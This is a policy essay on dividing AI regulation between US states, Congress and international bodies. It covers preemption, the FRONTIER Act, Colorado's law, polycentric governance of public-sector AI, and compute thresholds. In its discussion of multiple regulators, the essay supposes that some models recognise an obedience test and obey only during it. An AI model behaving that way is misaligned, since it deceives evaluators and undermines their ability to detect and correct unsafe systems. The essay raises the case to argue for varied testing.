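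The Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. That claim is too broad if applied to federal agencies in general, because a regulation can preempt state law if Congress authorized the agency to make it. A policy statement only announces how an agency reads the law, and judges can read it differently. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court refused to defer to the Food and Drug Administration's view that federal approval of a drug's label blocked a patient's lawsuit under state law.

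Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, states could not impose new substantive obligations on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting, or transparency about catastrophic risks from frontier models. States would keep their general laws, their rules for deployers and users, their protections for children and their control over what they buy. The preemption clause would probably survive *Murphy* because the bill also regulates developers directly in the same areas. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected that the bill would preempt state safeguards and give whistleblowers no way to report violations.

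On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised bill with "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws that are more protective than the federal one.

By the end of November, no court had ruled on the FTC's theory, and the task force had not won a ruling against a state AI law. Congress may act before the courts do. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) argues that the party can't wait until 2028 to deliver AI rules.

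Democrats will probably need Republican votes to pass a federal AI law. The day after the election, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) put their likely maximum at 56 senators and 261 representatives. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so Democrats would need at least 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to pass a law that President Trump opposed. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) predicts that the threat of a veto will favour light regulation. H.R. 9925 lapses when the old Congress ends in January, so someone will have to reintroduce it.

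### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado passed the broadest state AI law in May 2024. It covered systems that help make "consequential" decisions in fields such as housing, jobs, health care and education. Developers had to document their systems and take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination. According to Fu and Phillips-Robins, this was a large step because courts usually find discrimination only after it has happened, and they usually hold the employer or landlord responsible. Colorado's law put duties on developers before anyone had used their products.

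Governor Jared Polis had reservations about the law from the start. In August 2025 he called a special session to amend it, but legislators could not agree on changes and only delayed its effective date to 30 June 2026. Other states were reluctant to copy it. Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill, and Texas narrowed its own bill to little more than a ban on intentional misuse and some duties for state agencies.

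xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the Justice Department both sued to block the Colorado law. Preemption would have been a weak ground, because Congress had passed no AI statute for the law to conflict with. The dormant commerce clause was not much better after *Ross*, since Colorado treated local and outside developers alike. But no judge ruled on the suits before the legislature rewrote the law. On 14 May 2026 Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice, and EPIC complained that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

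Colorado had postponed the law months before the task force existed, and its governor had wanted changes before that, so the suits can't have started the state's retreat, though they may have hastened it. The episode is therefore little evidence of whether the federal government can defeat a state AI law in court. It does show that a state may abandon an expensive rule without Congress forcing it to, although companies spent two years preparing for duties that never took effect.

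### How Congress treated earlier technologies

Fu and Phillips-Robins studied how Congress had divided power over earlier technologies. They found that Congress seldom displaced state laws without replacing them with a federal rule, and that it usually had one of three reasons for displacing them.

One purpose of federal preemption has been to stop conflicting rules from dividing a national industry. In 1958, after fatal collisions between military and civilian aircraft that flew under different rules, Congress created a single agency to control the airspace. California set the first limits on car exhaust in the early 1960s, and carmakers argued that Los Angeles smog was a special case. They asked for national standards only when New York, Pennsylvania and other states began to consider their own rules. In 1967 Congress preempted state emission rules but let California apply for a waiver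 to keep stricter ones.

Congress has also preempted state law to restrain a single state. Vermont passed a law in 2014 that required labels on genetically modified food. Less than a month after it took effect, President Obama signed a much weaker federal standard that displaced it. Fu and Phillips-Robins think this was possible because Vermont stood alone, most experts thought its rule was misguided, and the rule might still have spread. Connecticut and Maine had passed label laws that would take effect once enough other states passed similar ones.

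The third reason was that few states had the expertise to inspect nuclear plants. Reactor accidents in Idaho and Michigan in the 1960s helped persuade Congress to create the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps two inspectors at every commercial nuclear site.

Congress can set uniform rules and still let states help enforce them. State officials enforce federal nutrition labeling rules, for example, but can't change what the labels must contain. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have similarly let state attorneys general enforce federal duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

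### Which conditions AI meets now

Fu and Phillips-Robins concluded in September 2025 that broad preemption was probably unnecessary for the time being. They wrote before California, New York and Illinois enacted their frontier AI laws, and before Colorado scaled back its own AI law.

| Condition for preemption | September 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| State rules conflict across a national market | Possible, but not yet happening | Three frontier laws overlap, with few clear conflicts |
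| One state's flawed rule may spread | Colorado was the best candidate | Less likely, since Colorado rewrote its law |
| The work needs federal expertise | Yes, for model development | Yes, but federal capacity is small |
| A federal rule is ready to replace state rules | No | Proposed but not passed |

The first condition has changed most. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act described the three states' laws as "closely related", which suggests that developers face more duplication than contradiction. But Fu and Phillips-Robins say the best time for preemption is after differing laws start to multiply and before states become attached to them, which may be now for frontier models.

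The evidence is weaker elsewhere. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 out of 1,134 bills. That count doesn't show whether the laws conflict, and many may be as narrow as the 2024 laws against AI-generated sexual images. Connecticut adopted a broad AI law in 2026 over CCIA's objections. It could become the next outlier, but only if its rules are both flawed and likely to spread.

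Federal expertise is a better argument for building federal capacity than for preempting state AI laws immediately. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that evaluates AI models, had an appropriation of about $15 million when Trahan's office described the June draft. The draft would have authorised $100 million a year for the center.

### One national rule or fifty

The case for a single rule is strongest for the development of frontier models:

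1. A developer trains one model and sells it everywhere, so a state that regulates training regulates it for the whole country.
2. People in other states bear some of the cost but have no vote on the rule.
3. After *Ross*, courts will seldom protect them, so Congress has to.
4. Several sets of rules on the same subject cost more than one and add little safety.
5. Congress will put an adequate rule in place of the ones it removes.

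Therefore Congress should make one rule for developing frontier models and stop states from adding to it.

The first three premises are sound for training, though not for a landlord's choice of screening software. The size of the cost in the fourth premise is uncertain. CCIA estimated in November 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, a figure that depends on CCIA's own assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and how AI affects productivity. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it doesn't measure what two similar transparency laws cost a frontier developer.

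The fifth premise matters most because, without an adequate federal rule, preemption removes a state law's benefits along with its costs, and many of those benefits also go to people in other states. The 2025 moratorium did not satisfy this premise at all. The FRONTIER Act satisfies it much better because it would require safety plans, audits and incident reports.

Defenders of state authority argue that nobody can yet list the risks that will need rules, so a permanent division of powers would rest on guesses. They also argue that states can respond while Congress is deadlocked, and that a bad state law does less damage than a bad national one. Colorado's retreat and the speed with which Congress overruled Vermont support this last claim. Bullock adds that the state laws in force in late 2025 did not significantly burden developers. This assessment predates the newer frontier laws, but those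 apply to few companies.

However, a state's mistake about frontier safety could cause widespread harm. If its rules led developers to reveal how to get round their security, for instance, people everywhere would be at risk. States also have less access than the federal government to classified evidence about weapons. These are reasons for federal rules on frontier models, but not for Congress to displace state rules on hiring, housing or schools.

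Bullock wants Congress to settle the division step by step, and has four suggestions:

- Preemption should cover only the subjects that the federal law itself regulates. A federal transparency law for frontier models could displace state transparency laws, but not rules on self-driving cars.
- Congress should displace narrow types of law that it already understands.
- If Congress wants no regulation at all in some area, it should decide that deliberately, as it did for air fares. It should not remove state laws now and promise a federal rule later.
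- Preemption should leave room for revision. Bullock suggests that a two-year limit might work, since even three years is a long time in AI.

Electricity is one of Bullock's main examples. At first, power stations served only customers within a few miles, and cities regulated them. States began to take over in 1907, as better transmission let companies sell over longer distances. Courts later struck down state rules on sales across state lines, and in 1935 Congress gave a federal agency control of interstate wholesale sales and left retail sales to the states, a division no one could have sensibly made in the 1880s.

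This is a convincing warning against deciding too early, but the process took about fifty years. There may not be that much time for trial and error with AI, and a two-year limit assumes that Congress can legislate every two years. If it can't, state laws will return when the limit expires, perhaps just as companies have adapted to the federal rule. The July FRONTIER Act follows Bullock's advice on scope quite closely, but its sponsors' summary mentions no expiry date.

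### Who decides which rule is stricter

A federal floor displaces very little state law, though it seems to offer something to both sides. Even without a preemption clause, a weak state law can't excuse a company from a stronger federal one. A floor relieves companies of some weaker state duties and protects stricter ones from the argument that Congress meant to displace them. Companies that want uniform rules would still have to track legislation in all fifty states.

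It also requires somebody to compare laws that differ in kind. Under the July bill, a large developer would have to hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance. A state might require an audit only every two years, but choose the auditor and require it to test the model itself. The state's audits would be deeper and more independent but less frequent. Whether the state law is "more protective" depends on how much depth, independence and frequency each matter.

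One rule is clearly stricter than another only if it is at least as demanding in every respect. Audit rules can differ in how often audits happen, how deep they go, who picks the auditor and which companies they cover. If a state rule were equally likely to be stricter or laxer than the federal rule on each of these four features, independently of the others, it would be stricter on all four only one time in 16. Legislators don't choose at random, but it will still be common for a state rule to be stricter in some respects and laxer in others.

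California's frontier AI law is stricter than the July federal bill for some companies and laxer for others. Its heavier duties apply to frontier developers with revenue above $500 million, regardless of their spending. The federal bill would count a frontier developer as "large" if it had revenue above $50 million and had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. A developer with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in spending would therefore be large only under the federal bill, while one with $600 million in each would be large only under California's law.

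A judge could compare the two laws as a whole or clause by clause. Comparing clauses lets a state keep the strictest parts of its law, but developers then face a combination of rules that neither legislature chose. A simpler rule would treat a state duty as an addition to the federal one whenever a company can meet both. In the audit example, the developer would do the federal audit every year and the state audit every two years, and nobody would have to rank them.

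Additional state requirements could become expensive for smaller developers. If all fifty states required a yearly audit costing $1 million each, a developer would pay $50 million a year. That is about 15% of yearly AI spending for a company that only just counts as large, but 1.5% for one at the $10 billion threshold of the bill's top tier. Few states would likely require an audit, and those that did could accept each other's.

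Making developers follow both federal and state requirements doesn't solve every case. The July bill would require a developer to publish its audit report with sensitive parts removed. If a state required the developer to publish the full report, it might be able to obey both laws. The public would learn more, but so might someone planning to steal the model. Greater transparency could therefore make people less safe, and judges are poorly placed to weigh that risk.

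The Commerce Department could decide instead, since the bill would give it a new under secretary for AI security. That official would have better technical advice, but would also belong to an administration that might want to eliminate state AI laws. California's waiver for car emissions offers another model. The state determines that its standards, taken together, are at least as protective as the federal ones, and the Environmental Protection Agency can refuse a waiver only if that finding is arbitrary or on a few other grounds. But this arrangement still depends on national politics, and in 2025 Congress and President Trump cancelled three of California's waivers.

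A federal floor would probably work best if it let a state make the first judgement, allowed courts to overturn that judgement only if it is unreasonable, and listed the few matters on which states may not exceed the floor. Security redactions belong on that list. The remaining disputes would be mostly about cost, which judges can assess more easily than the risk that someone will steal a model.

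## Polycentric governance and public services that use AI

*The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas* (Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren, 1961) argued that different services may suit governments of different sizes, and that overlapping governments can work together as a system. It was a reply to American reformers of big-city government. A resident of a big city might live under a city council, a county, a school district and a water district, and the reformers wanted to merge them into one metropolitan government. Most people in the dispute over preemption think much as those reformers did. They assume that when two governments have authority over the same thing, one of them must give way.

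### Many centres under shared rules

They called such a system polycentric because it has "many centers of decision making that are formally independent of each other". The centres may compete, cooperate, sign contracts or ask a higher authority to settle their disputes. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, Elinor Ostrom (2009) quotes the 1961 article's view that only research can show whether a particular set of governments behaves this way.

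The article's lead author, her husband Vincent, later admitted that it had neglected the rules under which the centres act. Vincent Ostrom (1972), in *Polycentricity*, defines a polycentric order as one whose members act independently but adjust to each other within a general system of rules. Such an order works efficiently only under certain conditions:

- Each unit of government is about as large as the area its service affects.
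- The units cooperate where they would all gain.
- Somebody can settle conflicts between them.

These conditions help to distinguish a working polycentric system from fragmentation. Suppose ten towns each buy software that predicts which families may lose their homes. The towns meet the last two conditions if they share their test results, pass on a family's case when the family moves, and can take disputes to a state court. If they do none of this, the system is fragmented.

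Federalism is a narrower idea than polycentric governance. Vincent Ostrom thought that the American constitution's federal design made the country polycentric, but a polycentric system can also include school districts and private firms that no constitution protects. Hooghe and Marks (2003), in *Unraveling the Central State, but How?*, distinguish two ways of dispersing authority. Type I, which they trace to federalism, has a few levels of general-purpose government, nested like Russian dolls. Everyone belongs to exactly one government at each level, and the boundaries usually last for decades.

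In Type II, each body has one task, memberships overlap, and bodies are created or dissolved as needs change. Public transport around San Francisco in the late 1970s had seven overlapping authorities, one of them just for the Golden Gate Bridge and its approaches. Hooghe and Marks cite a detailed study that found this worked well. A state legislature that regulates AI tutors belongs to Type I, while an institute that only tests these tutors for many school districts would belong to Type II. Many of the overlapping international bodies concerned with AI also belong to Type II.

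### Paying for a service and producing it

The 1961 article also distinguished provision from production. Providing a service means deciding what people will get and arranging to pay for it, while producing it means doing the work. A town can provide policing without employing any officers by paying the county sheriff to patrol its streets. Vincent Ostrom compares a government in this position to a "buyer's cooperative" that chooses suppliers for its residents from among other governments and private companies.

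This distinction weakens one argument for central control. Economies of scale are a reason to have a large producer, but a small government can still decide what to buy from it. However, the output of a public service is hard to measure, and a buyer who can't tell good work from bad has little influence over the producer.

### What small police forces did well

In the 1960s and 1970s, national commissions recommended abolishing most small American police forces. Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues tested whether larger forces did better. *Using Citizen Surveys to Evaluate the Organization of Policing* (Whitaker, Ostrom and Parks, 1977) describes how they matched neighbourhoods with similar housing, incomes and populations but different police forces, then surveyed the residents.

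The police studies began in Indianapolis, where the city force had over 1,100 officers and three independent towns beside the city had between 18 and 25 each. The city force did no better than the town forces on any measure. People in the matched city neighbourhoods were victims of crime more often and reported slower police responses. But the towns also spent more on policing, $12.76 per resident against an estimated $10.72, so the comparison does not show that they were more efficient. Results in Grand Rapids and Nashville also favoured the smaller forces. Chicago spent about 14 times as much per head as two poor Black villages nearby, but residents of similar city neighbourhoods reported no better experiences.

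A larger study of 44 St. Louis neighbourhoods gave more mixed results. The table shows how many neighbourhoods did better than average on four measures.

| Measure | Up to 10 officers (9 neighbourhoods) | 11 to 76 officers (24) | 436 or 2,200 officers (11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer crime victims | 7 | 10 | 5 |
| More residents say police respond very rapidly | 3 | 19 | 1 |
| More residents say police treat everyone equally | 7 | 11 | 5 |
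| Fewer residents know someone the police mistreated | 4 | 11 | 7 |

The medium-sized forces did best on speed, and the large forces did best at avoiding mistreatment. The small forces cost the least, at $7.20 to $20.56 per resident, compared with $19.29 to $52.77 for the large ones.

These results are good evidence against abolishing small forces just for being small. They are weaker evidence that small size itself improves policing, because towns that keep their own police may differ from city neighbourhoods in ways that matching on income and housing misses. Mastrofski's *Policing the Beat* found only "some support" for the small-scale hypothesis in 42 neighbourhoods. Boettke, Lemke and Palagashvili (2015) report in *Re-evaluating community policing in a polycentric system* that later studies found community policing, a reform that drew support from the Ostroms' work, generally ineffective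 once it spread widely, and they blame the way federal, state and local agencies interacted.

Small police forces relied on other agencies for some services. Ostrom, Parks and Whitaker (1976), in *Evaluating the Organization of Service Delivery*, studied 80 metropolitan areas with more than 1,400 police agencies. Only 8% of the agencies ran a crime laboratory and 15% trained their own recruits. The others relied on state agencies, regional academies or larger forces. This let small forces put a larger share of their officers on patrol. At 10 p.m., a typical force of 5 to 20 officers had a fifth to a quarter of them on the street, compared with about an eighth for a typical force of more than 150.

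Elinor Ostrom reports that policing was more efficient in areas where many forces provided direct services such as patrol but only a few bodies ran laboratories and radio communications. Hooghe and Marks explain that, in general, services that need expensive equipment get cheaper as more people share them, while services that consist mostly of people's time do not.

### Sharing a model between many governments

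In this respect, an AI model is like a crime laboratory. A model can be very expensive to train but costs almost nothing to copy, although running each copy takes computing power. Knowledge of what local people need is more like police patrol, because somebody has to gather it in each place. So a city could decide what a service is for, set its limits and audit its results, while a national body or a company produces the model.

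Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, built a model that uses Los Angeles County records to predict who is likely to become homeless. County agencies contact those people and offer help.

Suppose forty school districts want an AI tutor. Turning a general-purpose model into a tutor and testing it costs $4 million, and each district needs another $50,000 to try it with its own pupils and curriculum. A district acting alone would pay $4.05 million, but if all forty buy together and split the $4 million equally, each pays $150,000. The local trial is then a third of each district's bill, so a district short of money will be tempted to skip it.

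Separate trials of an AI system by different districts protect everyone if the districts share what they find. If each trial has a 10% chance of revealing a particular fault, and the chances are independent, there is a more than 98% chance that at least one of forty trials will reveal it. The districts also need to test in different ways, because forty districts that all run the supplier's own test learn little more than one would.

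The districts also need to agree on what they are buying together. If they vote on a single version of the tutor, they recreate a uniform rule, with the losses that Oates described. They could instead share the model and let each district choose the reading lists, the hours of use and whether teachers see pupils' conversations. Buying a benefits payment system jointly would require more caution, since one fault could stop payments in forty places on the same day. The buyers could reduce that risk by adopting the system one at a time.

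### Smart Check in Amsterdam

Amsterdam both provided and produced its own system. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, an algorithm to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. More than half of caseworkers' investigations found nothing wrong, and the city hoped to investigate fewer people while catching more errors. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project using the city's data and several versions of the model, which officials disclosed to journalists.

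City staff trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city tested whether different groups were equally likely to face a wrongful investigation. The first version failed this test in May 2022, when applicants with a non-Western nationality were nearly twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few governments do, and found that they wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. Its data scientists then changed the weight of different cases in the training data, and the difference between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants disappeared.

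Amsterdam tried the corrected model on real applications from April to July 2023, with an employee checking each case it flagged, according to the city's entry in the Dutch government's register of algorithms. After the number of investigations went up instead of down and the bias returned in the opposite direction, against Dutch nationals and women, the city abandoned the project.

The trial supports local auditing. Smart Check passed its fairness test on old cases but failed on new ones. A model that a ministry had tested could fail in the same way when a city started to use it, so each city would still need its own trial. A national producer would have had more data, which reduces chance errors but would not remove a bias that came from caseworkers' past decisions about whom to investigate.

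Local control also limited the damage. The Dutch national government had used an algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud, and over six years officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents. Amsterdam stopped after a short pilot. Local control alone does not explain the difference, because Rotterdam also ran its own welfare algorithm. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how that algorithm ranked people partly on their clothing and how well they spoke Dutch, and targeted single mothers with migrant backgrounds. Rotterdam suspended it only under outside pressure. Amsterdam had decided in advance what would count as failure and was willing to stop.

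The city did less well at using local knowledge. Its Participation Council, which includes welfare recipients, persuaded officials to drop some of the variables. In March 2022 the council asked them to end the experiment, but the city went ahead without its support. The council argued that the algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. At that rate, a model that caught eight in ten fraudulent applications and wrongly flagged one in ten honest ones would flag about four honest people for every fraudster, which supports the council's argument. Smart Check was looking for serious errors as well as fraud, so its ratio could have been better.

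### Thirty American systems

Dedyaev (2026), in *Algorithmic Governance in the United States*, compared 30 cases of AI in American government, ten each at the federal, state and municipal levels. Dedyaev sorted them into systems for control, which detect violations or restrict access to services, and systems for support, which speed up services or direct help to people. Five of the federal cases were for control, four were for support and one was mixed. Four of the state cases were for control and six for support, while two of the municipal cases were for control and eight for support. Dedyaev concludes that the level of government itself shapes how officials use AI.

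Thirty selected cases can't establish that. If the seven control systems were assigned at random among the 20 federal and municipal cases, a gap of at least five to two would appear about one time in three. The sorting is also debatable. Dedyaev counts the postal service's parcel-tracking system as control, and a district attorney's evidence software with face recognition as support. Reclassifying just the postal system as support would leave the federal level with more support than control. The ten state cases include two laws, Colorado's and Texas's, which are not deployments, and several programmes run by counties or local bodies.

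Dedyaev does not claim that the sample is representative and says the aim is to identify recurring patterns and mechanisms, which case studies can do. For example, none of the ten cities developed its complex systems entirely by itself. They bought finished products or worked with universities and charities, so they already separate provision from production.

Similar techniques can also have very different consequences. New York State's labour department uses risk scores to suspend or deny unemployment payments, often with no human involved at first. In Los Angeles County, a high score leads to an offer of help. A mistake in New York can leave someone without money for rent, but in Los Angeles it mostly wastes a caseworker's time. A council can therefore reasonably accept a less accurate model for finding people to help than for finding people to investigate.

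### Blame, evasion and dependence

When several bodies share a service, residents may not know whom to blame. If software wrongly stops a family's benefits, the city can blame the vendor, the vendor can blame the company whose model it uses, and both can blame the ministry that wrote the eligibility rules. The best solution is to require whoever provides the service to correct the error, and let them recover the cost from the vendor later. To do this, the city needs a contract that gives it access to the system's records. A single national system would not avoid the problem, since Dedyaev found that federal agencies' reliance on private suppliers also makes blame hard to assign. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes research in which a formal right of appeal raised benefit recipients' trust in AI only slightly.

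Having many centres of authority also makes it easier to find a lenient one. A vendor whose product fails an audit in one city can sell it in another, and a police force that may not use face recognition can ask a neighbouring force to run the search. Vincent Ostrom and colleagues accepted in 1961 that competition and collaboration between governments can do harm and may require central decisions. Ostrom later relied partly on injured people to complain to other officials, but people can't complain about an algorithm they don't know about. Shared rules are a better remedy. A state could require cities to publish failed audits and forbid them from having a neighbour do what they may not do themselves. Polycentric governance therefore needs a higher level of government with enough authority to enforce such rules.

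Small governments may be too weak to do their part in governing AI. Dedyaev reports that many cities have no audits, registers or formal appeals for their AI systems. *The Local Government Boundary Problem in Metropolitan Areas* adds that local boundaries produce unequal tax bases, so the places that most need help may be least able to pay for it. The police studies suggest that towns could share an audit office as they share a crime laboratory, and a state could pay for it. But before the office could audit a town's AI tutor, the town would have to decide for itself what good teaching is, whereas an officer who sends a sample to a laboratory already knows what to ask.

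Dependence on the same few suppliers is harder to fix. Forty districts with separate contracts are formally independent, but if they all use the same model, a price rise or a hidden fault affects every district. Vincent Ostrom described how a political boss who controlled every office could turn a polycentric government into a centralised one without changing its constitution. A dominant supplier could have a similar effect without intending it.

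*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) treats the concentration of computing power as a main constraint on collective control of AI, and discusses public computing centres and openly licensed models as alternatives. An open model lets a city keep running the version it has tested, whatever the developer does next. It does not protect the city from faults already in that version, and somebody still has to train its successor.

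How much this matters depends on the service. Amsterdam's own staff could build Smart Check because a risk score based on 15 facts doesn't need a frontier model, but a tutor that talks with children probably needs a large general-purpose one. School districts could protect themselves by using more than one supplier, but if the forty districts split into two groups and each group developed a tutor on a different company's model, the cost per district would rise from $150,000 to $250,000.

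## The case for and against global limits on computing power

Among AI governance powers, the power to stop the training of a dangerous model has the strongest case for being held above the national level. A government that lets a company train a model able to help terrorists make a virus endangers people everywhere, most of whom cannot vote in that country. UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a similar argument about pauses in AI development, warning that voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if they were "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied" (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

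### Why proposals focus on training compute

Nobody can reliably predict how dangerous a model will be before it is trained, but training compute is a rough guide because larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models. A government can estimate the compute used in a training run from the number of chips and how long they run. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) adds that large clusters of chips are easy to detect and that governments can deny chips to a buyer, which they can't do with an algorithm that someone has already published.

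A few companies also dominate the supply of advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the most advanced ones, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of them. A handful of governments could therefore enforce a limit far beyond their borders. But using this advantage against rivals weakens it. US export controls have given China a strong reason to build its own chip industry, and the more of these chips China can make itself, the more a global limit depends on its consent.

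### What the EU and California thresholds trigger

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model (partly by trying to make it misbehave), reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and guard the model against theft. The developer can try to show that the model is less capable than its compute suggests, and the Commission can impose the same duties on a capable model below the threshold.

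California's threshold is ten times the EU's. A developer that exceeds it has to publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Ten thousand advanced chips would reach the EU's threshold in under twelve days and California's in nearly four months.

A developer that passes either threshold takes on new duties but may carry on training, so neither threshold limits computing power. Both also depend largely on developers' own figures. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which three policy groups ask the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims, including those about compute.

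A fixed threshold also becomes less useful as training gets more efficient. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. If this continues, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ in about 27 months and 1.6 × 10²⁴ in four years, well below both thresholds. Chips are getting cheaper too, so more companies will pass the thresholds with models that are ordinary by then. An unchanged threshold would gradually cover more harmless models and miss more dangerous ones.

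The European Commission can adjust its computing threshold without a new law, and California already plans yearly reviews. Governments usually amend treaties much more slowly, so a global agreement would have to let a technical body change the threshold. Each reduction would also extend the agreement to more companies in more countries.

Training compute is also a poor predictor of how companies use a model afterwards. Neither threshold limits how many copies a company can run at once, although a thousand copies working together can do things that one can't.

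### Twenty regulators and one dangerous project

Economists call something a weakest-link good if everyone gets only as much of it as the least careful supplier provides. On an island with a sea wall, the lowest stretch of wall determines whether the island floods. Protection from a catastrophic AI model is similar. The audits in Besley and Coate's model are different, because one region's extra effort partly makes up for another's neglect.

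Suppose a company wants to train a model that would cause a catastrophe, and it can apply for permission in each of 20 countries. Each regulator has a 5% chance of approving the project by mistake, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 refuse is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the chance that at least one approves is 64%, compared with 5% for a single global regulator that is equally careful.

This result depends on the company being able to apply everywhere. If there were 20 dangerous projects, each tied to its own country, a global regulator that judged them separately with the same error rate would also let at least one through 64% of the time. A global regulator helps by stopping companies from searching for a lenient country, but it is not necessarily more careful than a national one.

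Regulators can also refuse projects that are safe and useful. Suppose each has a 20% chance of making that mistake:

| Who must approve | Chance that a catastrophic project goes ahead | Chance that a safe project does not |
|---|---|---|
| One global regulator | 5% | 20% |
| Any one of 20 | 64% | Almost 0 |
| All 20 | Almost 0 | 99% |
| At least 11 of 20 | Almost 0 | 0.3% |

If one project in a thousand is catastrophic, a single global regulator would prevent about 0.6 catastrophes and block about 200 useful projects per thousand, compared with a system in which any one of 20 regulators can approve a project. The global regulator is therefore the better choice only if a catastrophe does at least 340 times as much harm as a typical useful project does good. That is easy to believe of an engineered pandemic, but much harder to believe of discriminatory hiring software, which people can discover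 and correct.

The majority vote's result in the last row, the best in the table, relies on the regulators making independent mistakes, but they would probably read the same research and use similar tests. Suppose a test they all share misses the danger 3% of the time, and each regulator's own mistakes bring its error rate back up to 5%. The chance that at least one of 20 approves then falls from 64% to 36%, while the chance that a majority approves rises from almost nothing to 3%. If all their errors were shared, the number of regulators would make no difference.

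Companies or powerful governments might also capture a global regulator. Considering wrongful approval alone, a regulator that approved everything once captured would do worse than the 20 regulators only if its chance of capture exceeded 62%. Wrongful refusal is the more serious worry, because a captured regulator could block a favoured company's competitors or keep poorer countries from training models at all, and nobody could appeal to a different regulator.

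The numbers also don't account for what regulators can learn by using different tests. Suppose a global agency adopts a test of whether models obey human instructions, but some models recognise the test and obey only during it. Every country that uses the test will get the same reassuring result. An institute with a different test might reveal the mistake, so even if one body approved training runs, several would need to examine the models.

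### Three designs for an international body

The simplest design is a central agency with inspection powers. In *Governance of Superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, then leaders of OpenAI, suggested one modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would inspect AI projects above some threshold of capability or resources such as compute, require audits, and restrict how far developers could deploy their systems.

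Scher and colleagues (2025) went much further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. That limit is a hundredth of California's threshold, and developers have already exceeded it for many models. The agreement would also require developers to declare runs above 10²² operations and would subject any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to monitoring. At roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second each, 16 such chips would take about two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit, while 10,000 would take a little over a day.

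Yearly inspections of a large data centre would therefore be almost useless. Inspectors would need continuous evidence of what the chips were doing, and would have to distinguish training from answering customers' questions without learning the developer's secrets. The nuclear precedent is also weaker than it looks, because the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty don't have to accept the full inspections that other members do, whereas an AI agency would have to start by inspecting the United States and China.

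Trager and colleagues (2023) tried to avoid some of these problems in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. In their design, national governments keep the power to license developers, and an international organisation certifies the governments:

1. Countries agree on minimum standards for overseeing AI.
2. The organisation checks whether each country's laws and enforcement meet them.
3. Members refuse to import goods whose production relies on AI from uncertified countries.
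4. They can also refuse to export specialised chips to those countries.

They drew partly on aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well governments supervise airlines, and the United States restricts new services by airlines from countries that fall short.

Governments give up less under this design because foreign inspectors need not examine every model. It also fits subsidiarity's duty to help, since a country that fails certification can get advice and try again. If certification reduced each regulator's chance of a mistaken approval from 5% to 1%, the chance that at least one of 20 approved the catastrophic project would fall from 64% to 18%. That is most of the reduction in risk that a single regulator would provide, and countries would keep their own licensing.

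The design relies on trade penalties, which work poorly against the largest economies. Few countries could afford to stop buying Chinese or American goods. It also covers only civilian AI, so a government could move its most dangerous project into its army.

In the third design, several overlapping bodies each do part of the work. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, compared this approach with a single international institution. A central body can have more political weight, coordinate policies better and spare small countries the cost of attending many meetings. It can also be slow. In one of their examples, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% tariff cut in 1947, while 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut in talks that began in 1986. They add that strict rules discourage countries from joining a central body,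 while lax rules achieve little.

Their main worry about separate bodies is forum shopping, in which governments take an issue to whichever body suits them. In discussing their work, Schiff adds that some trade-offs are unclear. Separate bodies may adapt faster to local needs, but a central body with enough capacity can make more thorough reforms.

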